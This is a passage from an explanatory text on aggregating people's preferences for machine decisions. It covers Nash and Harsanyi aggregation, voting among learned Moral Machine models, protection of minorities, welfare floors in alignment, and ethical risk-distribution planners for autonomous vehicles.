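The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of this kind in his 1950 theory of bargaining. A percentage change in one person's value changes the product by the same percentage. Moving from C to B gives two people 20% more and the third 20% less, which multiplies the product by 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.152. Moving from B to A gives two people 50% more and the third 75% less, which reduces the product by almost half. Under this rule, a larger total can therefore outweigh some inequality, but an option that leaves anyone close to zero tends to score poorly.

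### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Now multiply person 3's numbers by ten.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 810 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 40 | 52 | 1,440 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 1,250 | 5 |

The sum now picks C and maximin picks A, while the product still picks B.

Perhaps person 3 used a scale from 0 to 100 while the others used 0 to 10. In that case the situation is the same as before, and the results under the sum and maximin have reversed only because of her scale. But person 3 may have ten times as much at stake, for example because she could lose a leg and the others could only get bruises. The result under the sum should then change, and the product leaves out something important. We can't tell from her choices which explanation is correct, because she would choose the same way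 on either scale.

Each rule needs a different kind of comparison. The sum needs one point to mean the same gain for everyone. Maximin needs levels that can be compared across people, since it has to identify who is worst off. The product needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. If we add 10 to each of person 3's original numbers, the products become 891, 504 and 375, and the rule switches from B to A. The product also stops being useful when someone's value for an option is zero, because that option then scores zero however well everyone else fares.

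The designer can avoid this problem by rescaling everyone's numbers so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. The sums are then 2 for A, 1.25 for B and 1 for C, whichever scale person 3 used. But this treats the person facing a bruise as having as much at stake as the person who could lose a leg. The designer can instead measure something with the same unit for everybody, such as years of life. This requires the moral judgement that a year is worth the same to each person, but that judgement is at least visible.

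### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's imaginary observer, who might turn out to be anyone, was one of his two arguments for adding up utilities. The other is his aggregation theorem of 1955, which needs no such observer. It has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects follow expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences, meaning those of whoever judges on everyone's behalf, follow it too.
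3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is also indifferent.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iU_i+b$$

If society must also prefer any prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights are all positive.

A coin toss shows why other formulas fail. Suppose heads gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and tails gives them 1 and 9. Each has an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and getting 5 for certain. By the third assumption, society must be indifferent too. The sum meets this condition, because it is 10 either way. But if society uses the product as its utility, the toss has a utility of 9 and the certain outcome 25. An egalitarian may think the product gives the better answer here, since the toss is sure to leave someone with 1, but she would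 have to reject one of the assumptions.

Amartya Sen and, later, the economist John Weymark objected to the common reading of the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism. They argued that the utilities in it describe how people choose between risks, and that nothing in the theorem shows these utilities measure welfare. Suppose people are cautious, so that the utility that explains each person's choices is the square root of their welfare. One option gives two people welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has more total welfare (100 against 72), but the second has more total utility (6 + 6 = 12 against 10 + 0 = 10). A society that satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions and weights both people equally would therefore choose the second option, which has less total welfare.

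Defenders can answer that the risks a person would take for something are the best measure of how much it matters to her, so utility of this kind is welfare. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also allows society to count one person a thousand times as much as another. And it takes the probabilities as given, though a pedestrian and a robot may estimate different probabilities that the robot will hit her.

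### An election among models

Respondents also disagree about how a machine should decide. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) propose an election in which models of the people consulted vote. They intend it for dilemmas that self-driving cars cannot avoid by technical means and that no law settles.

They started with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 users of the Moral Machine, about 14 per person. Each outcome had 23 features, including the number of characters of each type. They then estimated a separate set of weights, $\beta_i$, for each person. The model works like Kim and colleagues', but it uses the normal distribution's S-shaped curve instead of the logistic one and does not pool answers across people.

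A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore averaged the weights in advance:

$$\bar\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

The last step is the vote. The averaged model gives a probability for every possible ranking of the car's options, and each probability stands for the share of an electorate that holds that ranking. The designer would normally have to choose a voting rule, and common rules can pick different winners. Plurality counts only first places, while the Borda count gives points for every place above last. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this choice by using a relation called swap-dominance.

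Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as many voters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. The numbers below come from one of their examples, with 100 voters and with manoeuvres in place of letters.

| Braking above swerving left | Voters | The two exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, left, right | 35 | Left, brake, right | 35 |
| Brake, right, left | 10 | Left, right, brake | 10 |
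| Right, brake, left | 10 | Right, left, brake | 0 |

Braking swap-dominates swerving left because every ranking on the left of the table has at least as many voters as its partner. It also swap-dominates swerving right. Under plurality, braking and swerving left tie with 45 first places each. Under the Borda count, braking wins with 135 points, against 125 for swerving left and 40 for swerving right.

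Noothigattu and colleagues prove more generally that an option that swap-dominates all the others will win or tie under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never hurts an option when voters rank it higher. In the averaged model, the option with the highest score always swap-dominates the rest, so the car only has to calculate one score per option and choose the highest. Removing losing options never changes that choice, whereas in another of their examples, an ordinary Borda count changes its winner after two losing options drop out.

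This makes the vote very fast, but the averaging determines the result beforehand. Suppose two respondents prefer braking by 1 point and a third prefers swerving by 3. The average favours swerving by a third of a point. If the three models voted separately, the first two would each choose braking with a probability of 84% and the third almost never would, so braking would win with about 56% of the vote. The third respondent's large gap may not show that she cares more, because these weights also grow when someone answers more consistently, so the problem of comparing people's scales also arises among respondents.

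Such conflicts were rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings drawn from randomly chosen individual models. The two choices matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little, but they don't measure how well each individual model matched the person it represents.

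Simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that many users did not answer enough questions for an accurate model of their preferences. With 20 simulated voters, ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, voting with the learned models picked the correct winner from five options 84.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 92.4% with 100 comparisons per voter, but fell to 74.6% with 30 comparisons and 20 features. Real users had answered about 14 questions each, on 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out when the models are averaged, which is plausible for random mistakes but not for the biases of a self-selected sample.

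Some of them later helped build a similar system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. They were also better informed than visitors to a website, since they knew the charity's work.

### How minorities fare under averaging

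Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often a minority gets its way when a designer averages weights. They assume two groups, each with one set of weights shared by all its members, and dilemmas that vary evenly in every direction. They count only the decisions on which the groups disagree.

Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the groups disagree more often the wider the angle between their arrows. The average lies somewhere between the two. The minority's share of the disputes is the angle from the majority's arrow to the average, divided by the angle between the groups:

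$$\text{share}=\frac{\angle(\theta_C,\theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D,\theta_A)}$$

Here $\theta_A$ is the majority's arrow, $\theta_D$ the minority's and $\theta_C$ the average. For a minority of 30%, the results are as follows.

| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

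The minority always wins a smaller share of decisions than its share of the population, and it wins the fewest when its values differ most from the majority's. Opposite weights cancel out when a designer averages them, so the result favours the majority.

Dishonest reports make this worse. Suppose the majority cares only about how many people survive, with weights of (1, 0), and the minority cares only about protecting pedestrians, with weights of (0, 1). If both report honestly, the minority wins 25.8% of disputes. But the majority can claim weights of about (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted pedestrians harmed. The average weight on pedestrians is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, and the car does exactly what the majority wants. The minority can't improve this result by changing its own report.

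Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. No equilibrium exists when the groups are almost opposite, which for a 30% minority means an angle of about 155° or more between them. Each group can then always gain by revising its report after seeing the other's.

Moral Machine users could not enter their weights directly and did not know how others were answering, so they probably did not manipulate the results like this. Members of a small panel that meets regularly could learn to do so. The result for honest reports is more worrying because it requires no bad faith, although real groups are less uniform than those in the model.

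A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof for individuals in Feffer and colleagues' setup, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. In a random dictatorship, the machine picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked. Freedman's kidney program, which drew a new set of weights for each pair, worked similarly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who analysed such lotteries in the 1970s, found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance.

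### Taking turns over many decisions

A machine that makes many decisions can give minorities their share of those decisions without a lottery. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study voters who say which options they approve of in each round. If the most popular option always wins, a fixed group of 51% of the voters can decide every round. Their basic requirement is that a group that agrees in every round should approve of a share of the decisions at least as large as its share of the voters.

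Sequential Phragmén is one rule that achieves this. It adapts a method that Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed for Swedish elections in the 1890s. Each decision creates a load of 1, shared among the voters who approve of the chosen option. The rule chooses the option that keeps the highest load on any voter as low as possible, so voters who have won earlier decisions are less likely to win the next one.

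Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. If the seven win the first decision, each carries a load of 1/7. A second win would bring each of them to 2/7, still less than the 1/3 that each of the three would carry if they won, so the seven win again. A third win would bring each of the seven to 3/7, which is more than 1/3, so the three win the third decision. After ten decisions, the larger group has won seven and the smaller group three.

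Chandak and colleagues examine two other rules. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter the same budget, and those who approve of a decision pay for it. Proportional Approval Voting gives a voter's first approved decision a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then selects the sequence of decisions with the highest total.

The three rules differ in what they guarantee. Under the weaker guarantee, a decision counts toward a group's share if any member approves of it, even if a different member approves each time. Under the stronger guarantee, at least one member must approve of enough decisions to fill the whole share.

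| Rule | What it must know in advance | Groups that always agree | Groups that sometimes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Weaker guarantee | Weaker guarantee |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of decisions | Stronger guarantee | Neither guarantee |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Everyone's votes in all rounds | Stronger guarantee | Stronger guarantee |

Sequential Phragmén can noticeably underrepresent a group. In an example with ten voters and ten rounds, six voters have an option they all approve of, so at least one of them should approve of six decisions. Under Sequential Phragmén, each of the six approves of only five, while three other voters approve of all ten. However, it is the only one of the three rules that a self-driving car could use as it stands, because the car can't know which dilemmas it will meet, or how many.

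Chandak and colleagues also tried the rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model for each country and let the models vote on new dilemmas. They measured fairness by how equal the number of approved decisions was across countries. Unless the countries' preferences were already very similar, voting gave much fairer results than a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country.

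This answers Feffer and colleagues' complaint about averaging, but it makes decisions less consistent. Two pedestrians in identical situations could be treated differently because it was a different group's turn to win. That seems acceptable for choosing which food pantry gets a charity's next delivery, but much less so for choosing whom a car hits. The rules also count every decision equally, however much is at stake. A voter can sometimes gain by hiding her support for an option that will win anyway, since she then carries none of its load.

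### Limits on harm

A designer could limit how badly the machine may treat anyone's preferences, instead of giving groups turns. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this for any machine that repeatedly chooses between two options. Its examples include chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of two answers.

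For each decision *z*, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two options' features. A machine with weights θ chooses the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)$, where σ is the logistic curve. The machine's impact is

$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

This is a list of how much of each feature the machine delivers per decision, on average, compared with tossing a coin. The value of the machine to person *n*, whose own weights are $\theta_n$, is then simply

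$$U_n=\theta_n^{\top}\psi$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues call $U_n$ welfare, but they estimate it from people's choices. For a respondent who judges kidney patients, $U_n$ therefore measures how well the machine's decisions match her preferences, not how the patients fare.

Suppose a hospital's program faces two equally common decisions. In the first, one patient would gain four more years of life than the other, who has waited two years longer. The second is the same except that the difference in years of life is three. Mira counts only years of life and Tom counts only years of waiting, each at one point per year. If the program always maximises years of life, its impact is (1.75, −1), so it scores 1.75 for Mira and −1 for Tom.

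| Policy | First decision | Second decision | Mira | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Life years | Life years | 1.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Nobody below −0.5 | Life years | Coin toss | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nobody below 0 | Life years | Waiting time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Random dictatorship | Coin toss | Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Welfare is a weighted sum of the machine's impact, although it depends on the machine's weights in a more complicated way. A limit such as "nobody below 0" is therefore a straight line that cuts off part of the set of possible impacts, and linear programming, a standard method, can find the best remaining point. The solution is always equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who need protection. In this example, a floor of 0 leads to the same decisions as giving Mira a weight of 1 and Tom any weight between 1.5 and 2. Raising the floor as far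 as possible gives maximin, which here puts both people's welfare at about 0.08.

Designers can write other commitments in the same form. For example, they can require a person to accept a loss only if it brings a large enough gain for everyone together. Wojtowicz and colleagues appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum. The theorem supports the form of their formula, but Sen and Weymark's objection still applies. It is stronger here because Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate the utilities from choices about other people.

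### Procedures that reward honesty

Choosing the option with the highest total is easy to manipulate. If Tom claims that a year of waiting is worth three points, waiting outweighs years of life in both decisions, and the program makes the choices he prefers. A floor of 0 for both people would limit the damage but not remove his incentive to misreport his values, because the claim would still raise his true score from 0 to 0.125.

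Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a procedure is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which impacts are on a person's menu, and the machine delivers the one she likes best. One family of such procedures holds a separate vote on every decision and counts only which option each person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating gains nothing. Random dictatorship belongs to this family. Instead of drawing a person at random, a developer can build a single model that randomizes its answers in the right proportions, which gives each person the same expected welfare.

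The loss from ignoring how strongly people feel has no upper limit. If a few people care intensely about something and most people lean slightly the other way, a random dictatorship mostly follows the majority and can lose nearly all of the total value that was achievable.

RLHF falls between these cases. An annotator who would choose one answer 60% of the time can pull the model further towards her view by choosing it every time. If all annotators already answer with complete consistency, none of them can do this, and RLHF becomes a set of separate votes.

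### Four sets of real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the framework on choices about kidney patients, food donations, chatbot answers and Moral Machine dilemmas. The table shows how much of the highest total a random dictatorship lost and how well two kinds of utility predicted each person's answers.

| Domain | Average majority | Total lost | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squared terms |
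|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Moral Machine | 70.5% | 41.8% | 60.1% | 58.6% |

The loss was smallest where people agreed most about individual decisions. Even there, guaranteeing honesty reduced the total by almost a sixth, which is a lot to give up if the respondents had little reason to lie.

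Among the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers, some scored below zero whether the method was choosing the highest total, RLHF or random dictatorship, meaning that a coin toss would have suited them better. Floors removed these cases but lowered the average, because they accommodated a small number of people with unusual preferences. The calculation does not settle the moral question of whether everyone else should give up that much for them.

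The framework assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, which can include extra ones such as the square of the years waited. Squared terms clearly improved predictions only for kidney patients, and ignoring them there would have lost about 1% of the total. The loss was at most 4% in the other domains. But squared terms can't capture features that matter only in combination, as some did in Keswani and colleagues' interviews. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested combinations only on the Moral Machine data, where they did not help.

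The accuracy of the estimates is a larger worry. The linear model predicted individual Moral Machine answers correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A guarantee that nobody falls below zero applies only to the estimated preferences, and these are rough enough that some people could be well below zero without the designer knowing. The 41.8% loss may also be too high, since errors in the estimates make people look more divided than they are. The framework also assumes that the designer knows roughly which decisions the machine will face.

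### Decision-maker, subjects and planner

So far, a single planner has chosen the rule and the machine has followed it. In practice, the organisation that runs a machine has its own goals. A fuller model therefore separates three kinds of utility: that of the decision-maker, that of the decision subjects (the people its decisions affect), and that of the social planner, which ranks outcomes for society. The table uses invented numbers to apply this model to a delivery company that sets its robots' speed.

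| Speed | Company | Customers | Pedestrians | Subjects' total | Total with company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | −9 | −3 | 7 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 10 |
| Slow | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

The company chooses the fast setting. A city that adds up the subjects' welfare prefers the medium one, even if it also counts the company's profit. A city that applies maximin to the subjects' welfare prefers the slow one.

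The city doesn't control the robots, so it has to change what the company wants or is allowed to do. A charge of 3 for using the fast setting would lower the company's score for that setting to 7 and make medium its best choice. To get the slow setting, the city would need to charge more than 7 for fast and more than 5 for medium, or ban both. An engineer who trained the robots only on the company's utility would not have answered any of the city's questions, including whether profit should count at all.

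## Dividing risk among road users

Self-driving cars divide risk among road users even when no crash is imminent. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. If the car moves right, its passengers are safer but the cyclist is in more danger.

Earlier research on crashes focused on whom the car should hit. Researchers turned to risk partly because a real car needs a method that works with probabilities. Such a method also covers unavoidable crashes, where some probabilities are close to 1. In European Scientist's *Safer algorithm for self drive cars*, the business ethics researcher Franziska Poszler says that traditional theories led to a "dead end" because in many situations the car could not avoid violating some principle.

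Decisions framed in terms of risk are still decisions about life and death. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving half a metre to the right raises a cyclist's chance of being killed by one in ten million, and that a company's cars pass cyclists a hundred million times a year. If the cars move over on every pass, about ten more cyclists will die each year, even though no single decision involves choosing who dies.

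### Maximin in a crash

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm for cars that cannot avoid endangering someone. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. Leben took the idea from John Rawls, who thought fair principles are those people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Leben argued that self-interested people would choose this rule, known as maximin, if they did not know which person in the crash they would be.

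Another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, objected that Leben's algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. For example, suppose one manoeuvre leaves one person with a 1% chance of survival and nine others with a 99% chance each, while another leaves all ten with a 2% chance each. The algorithm picks the second, because 2% is more than 1%. On average, about nine people would survive the first manoeuvre, and most likely nobody would survive the second.

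Someone equally likely to be any of the ten people would have an 89% chance of surviving the first manoeuvre and a 2% chance of surviving the second, so even Leben's starting point seems to favour the first unless people are extremely cautious, though a defender can answer that real crashes seldom offer such lopsided options. Later planners kept a version of maximin but combined it with other principles.

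### A planner in four steps

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works in four steps:

1. Generate many trajectories that the car could follow next, and calculate every road user's risk on each one.
2. Sort the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
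3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the best level that has any.
4. Follow the cheapest one for a single time step, then start again.

To find the risks, the planner uses a neural network to predict where each road user will go, as a normal distribution around the most likely path. It then calculates the probability *p* of a collision at each moment from these distributions and the road users' shapes.

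It then estimates the harm *H* to each party on a scale from 0 to 1. This depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change that party's velocity:

$$\Delta v_A=\lvert\vec v_A-\vec v_B\rvert\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here *m* is mass, and the first factor is the relative speed of the two parties. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

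A logistic curve converts this change into harm:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without such protection. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ accounts for where the impact lands. *H* is the probability of a serious injury, so certain death and a certain but survivable serious injury both score 1. The researchers chose this measure because they did not want to rank death against lifelong disability. They also left out age and other personal features, in line with the German rule, although the same impact injures an old person more easily than a young adult.

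Each road user's risk on a trajectory is the highest value that *p* × *H* reaches at any moment. Collision probabilities at successive moments depend on each other, so the planner cannot treat them as separate dangers. But taking the peak gives a car the same score for driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds as for one.

### The maximum acceptable risk

The second step compares each trajectory's risk with a threshold, $R_{\max}$. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car has to stay behind, however much time it would save by overtaking. For its own occupants, the planner combines the risks of colliding with different road users:

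$$R=1-\prod_i(1-R_i)$$

Two separate risks of 0.02 therefore make 0.0396.

The threshold cannot be zero, because a car allowed no risk could never move. Speed limits and rules on safe distances already set such a threshold implicitly. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a number, but they suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication and expect people to demand considerably more safety from machines.

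Sometimes every trajectory exceeds the risk threshold $R_{\max}$, for example when a child runs into the road. The planner then ignores comfort and travel time and chooses the trajectory with the lowest risk cost, but someone's risk may still exceed $R_{\max}$.

### Total risk, equality and worst harm

Among valid trajectories, the planner adds costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost includes three terms that apply to everybody. With *n* road users, they are

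$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, so minimising it is the utilitarian choice. $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks. $J_M$ depends only on the worst harm anyone could suffer, not on how likely that harm is. Leben applied maximin to probabilities of survival, so his rule and $J_M$ can disagree.

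Geisslinger gives a pair of options for each term to show why he doesn't rely on any of them alone.

| Only goal | Chosen option | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1, the other no risk | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equal risks | Both are certain to suffer harm 1 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other no risk |
| Least worst harm | One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1 |

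The second choice is absurd. The other two are more debatable, since some people would accept a guaranteed moderate injury to avoid a 50% chance of the worst possible injury.

A hypothetical case shows what happens when a planner combines the terms. A car can squeeze past a cyclist or cross the centre line, which gives the cyclist more room but endangers an oncoming driver. It can also cross the line much too fast.

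| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | $J_B$ | $J_E$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| Cross the line | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Cross it too fast | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

Squeezing past has the lowest average risk, but crossing the line ranks first if equality and average risk have the same weight. It still ranks first as long as the weight on equality is more than 0.15 times the weight on average risk.

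But with equal weights, crossing the line too fast also scores better than squeezing past, although it is worse for two people and better for nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this case a designer can avoid this result by keeping the weight on equality below 0.9 times the weight on average risk, or by setting $R_{\max}$ below 0.05, but other cases would need other limits.

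The planner also adds a term for the worst harm each option could cause. In this example, a collision would cause the cyclist harm of 0.5 and a head-on crash would cause harm of 0.8. Harms are much larger numbers than risks, so the planner raises them to a power γ to bring this term into a similar range. The value of γ also determines who faces more danger here. If γ is 10, the total is 0.054 for squeezing past and 0.132 for crossing the line at the safer speed, so the car squeezes past. If γ is 20, the totals are 0.053 and 0.037, and the car crosses the line.

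Averaging over road users also gives each person's risk less weight when more people are present. A risk of 0.05 to one cyclist adds 0.025 to the average if there are two road users and 0.005 if there are ten. If the car could save time worth 0.01 on the same scale by driving close to the cyclist, the average-risk term would prevent this with two road users but not with ten, even though the cyclist is in the same danger in both cases.

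### Discounts for responsibility

The fourth term gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues assign each road user a number $r_i$, from 0 to just under 1, for three kinds of reasons:

- Breaking traffic rules: the planner works out the area that a road user can reach physically and legally. Someone who could be hit only outside that area is responsible for avoiding the collision.
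- Bringing danger into traffic: motor vehicles get a small discount that depends on their mass, because traffic would kill hardly anyone without them.
- Having room to act: a driver who runs into the car ahead had the means to avoid it.

One aim is to stop pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will brake. In Geisslinger's thesis, the complete risk cost is

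$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_iR_i$$

The formula went through several versions. One copy of the 2022 preprint subtracts $w_BJ_B$ at the end, apparently a misprint, since this would cancel the average-risk term. In another copy, Geisslinger and colleagues subtract the responsibility term but do not divide it by *n*. Without that division, if there were three road users, the risk to anyone whose $r_i$ exceeded one third would count negatively towards total risk. The car could then improve that part of its score by endangering them, although Geisslinger and colleagues write that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit. Geisslinger recognises this danger in his thesis. Dividing by *n* removes it, because each person's risk then has a weight of $w_B(1-r_i)/n$, which is always positive.

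Suppose the cyclist in the example has broken a rule and $r_i$ is 0.5. Squeezing past then has an advantage of about 0.009 on average risk, up from 0.005. The discount doesn't apply to equality or worst harm, so crossing the line still wins if equality has the same weight as average risk and worst harm has none.

A car can also detect only what someone did, not why. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is running for his life, but the planner would discount both by the same amount. They leave open how large the discount should be for each kind of violation.

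### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights. For his thesis, Geisslinger designed an online survey with nine questions, each about two imaginary people and two options. In the example he shows participants, option A gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other no risk. Option B gives one a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1.

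Both options have an average risk of 0.24. Option A has the smaller worst harm, and option B divides the risk more equally, so a participant who picks A puts more weight on the worst harm than on equality. A program then looks for three weights that add up to 1 and fit all nine answers as closely as possible.

This bases the weights on judgements that people can understand, but the weights may not suit a real car. Collision probabilities on the road are usually close to zero, far below 70% or 80%. The question also compares the harms directly, as a difference of 0.4, while a planner with a high exponent shrinks them. A weight of one third on the worst harm would therefore mean quite different things in the two settings.

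### Two thousand simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from several countries. They took some from recordings of real traffic and designed others to be dangerous. They compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which takes no account of risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they analysed the 100 highest for each group of road users.

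Both risk-aware planners lowered the risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same as the selfish planner did, but clearly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles because collisions injure them more severely. This falls short of a 2020 request by an expert group appointed by the European Commission that vulnerable road users get a similar level of protection to other road users.

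The simulated accidents support the result less clearly. Total harm to all other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The comparison of risks also favours the ethical planner, because it uses the same risk estimates that this planner minimises.

The other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility out of the test. The results therefore don't show whether the discounts would make pedestrians more careful. The researchers set the remaining weights equal, purely as an illustration. The risk estimates covered uncertainty about where others would go, but not mistakes by the car's sensors. Their university in Munich, TUM, announced that road tests would follow in a research vehicle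 called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Can one formula hold rival principles?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the criticism is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other.

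Maximin may be an example of the first problem. Rawls wanted a society's basic institutions to favour those who are worst off over their lives, not those who would be hurt most if a manoeuvre went wrong. The cyclist with the highest value of *H* may be the richest and healthiest person on the street. A maximin term could still be worth including, but it would need its own justification.

Geisslinger's thesis partly answers the second problem. It treats conflicts between principles as a reason to combine them, because each leads to bad choices by itself. This explains why a planner might use several principles, but not why adding them up is the right way to settle a conflict. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in equality can make up for any increase in average risk, and someone who thinks one principle should come first would reject that trade.

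### Risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners should estimate risk from each road user's perspective. For example, when a car overtakes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and cuts in front, the car's sensors may show a safe gap even though the other driver hasn't seen the car.

Geisslinger's planner uses a harm formula that gives the cyclist and the car different values, so the objection that it treats risk as the same for both sides is only partly right. The planner does leave out differences in what each side knows about the other's movements.

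Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate two risks for every pair: $R^{e\leftarrow o}$ from the car's perspective and $R^{o\leftarrow e}$ from the other road user's. With *N* others, the egoistic and altruistic costs are

$$J_e=\frac{w_R}{N}\sum_t\gamma_t\sum_oR_t^{e\leftarrow o},\qquad J_a=\frac{w_R}{N}\sum_t\gamma_t\sum_oR_t^{o\leftarrow e}$$

where *t* runs over the coming moments, $\gamma_t$ is a discount for how far ahead each moment is, and $w_R$ sets the importance of risk relative to travel. The collective cost is the average of the two. Risks add up over time here, so driving beside a cyclist for longer does count as more dangerous. The collective cost has no separate term for equality or the worst harm, and apart from the discounting it works like a utilitarian sum.

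Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios at junctions, at merging lanes and on a highway. The altruistic and collective costs also depend on how unsure other road users are about what the car will do. No good model of this uncertainty exists yet, so they set it by hand to low, moderate or high.

In one scenario, the car had to turn left at a T-junction. With the egoistic cost, it turned before another vehicle arrived, and with the other two it stopped to let that vehicle pass. In another, it had to merge between two vehicles. With the collective cost, it accelerated into a narrow gap when others were fairly sure of its movements, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind them when they were less sure.

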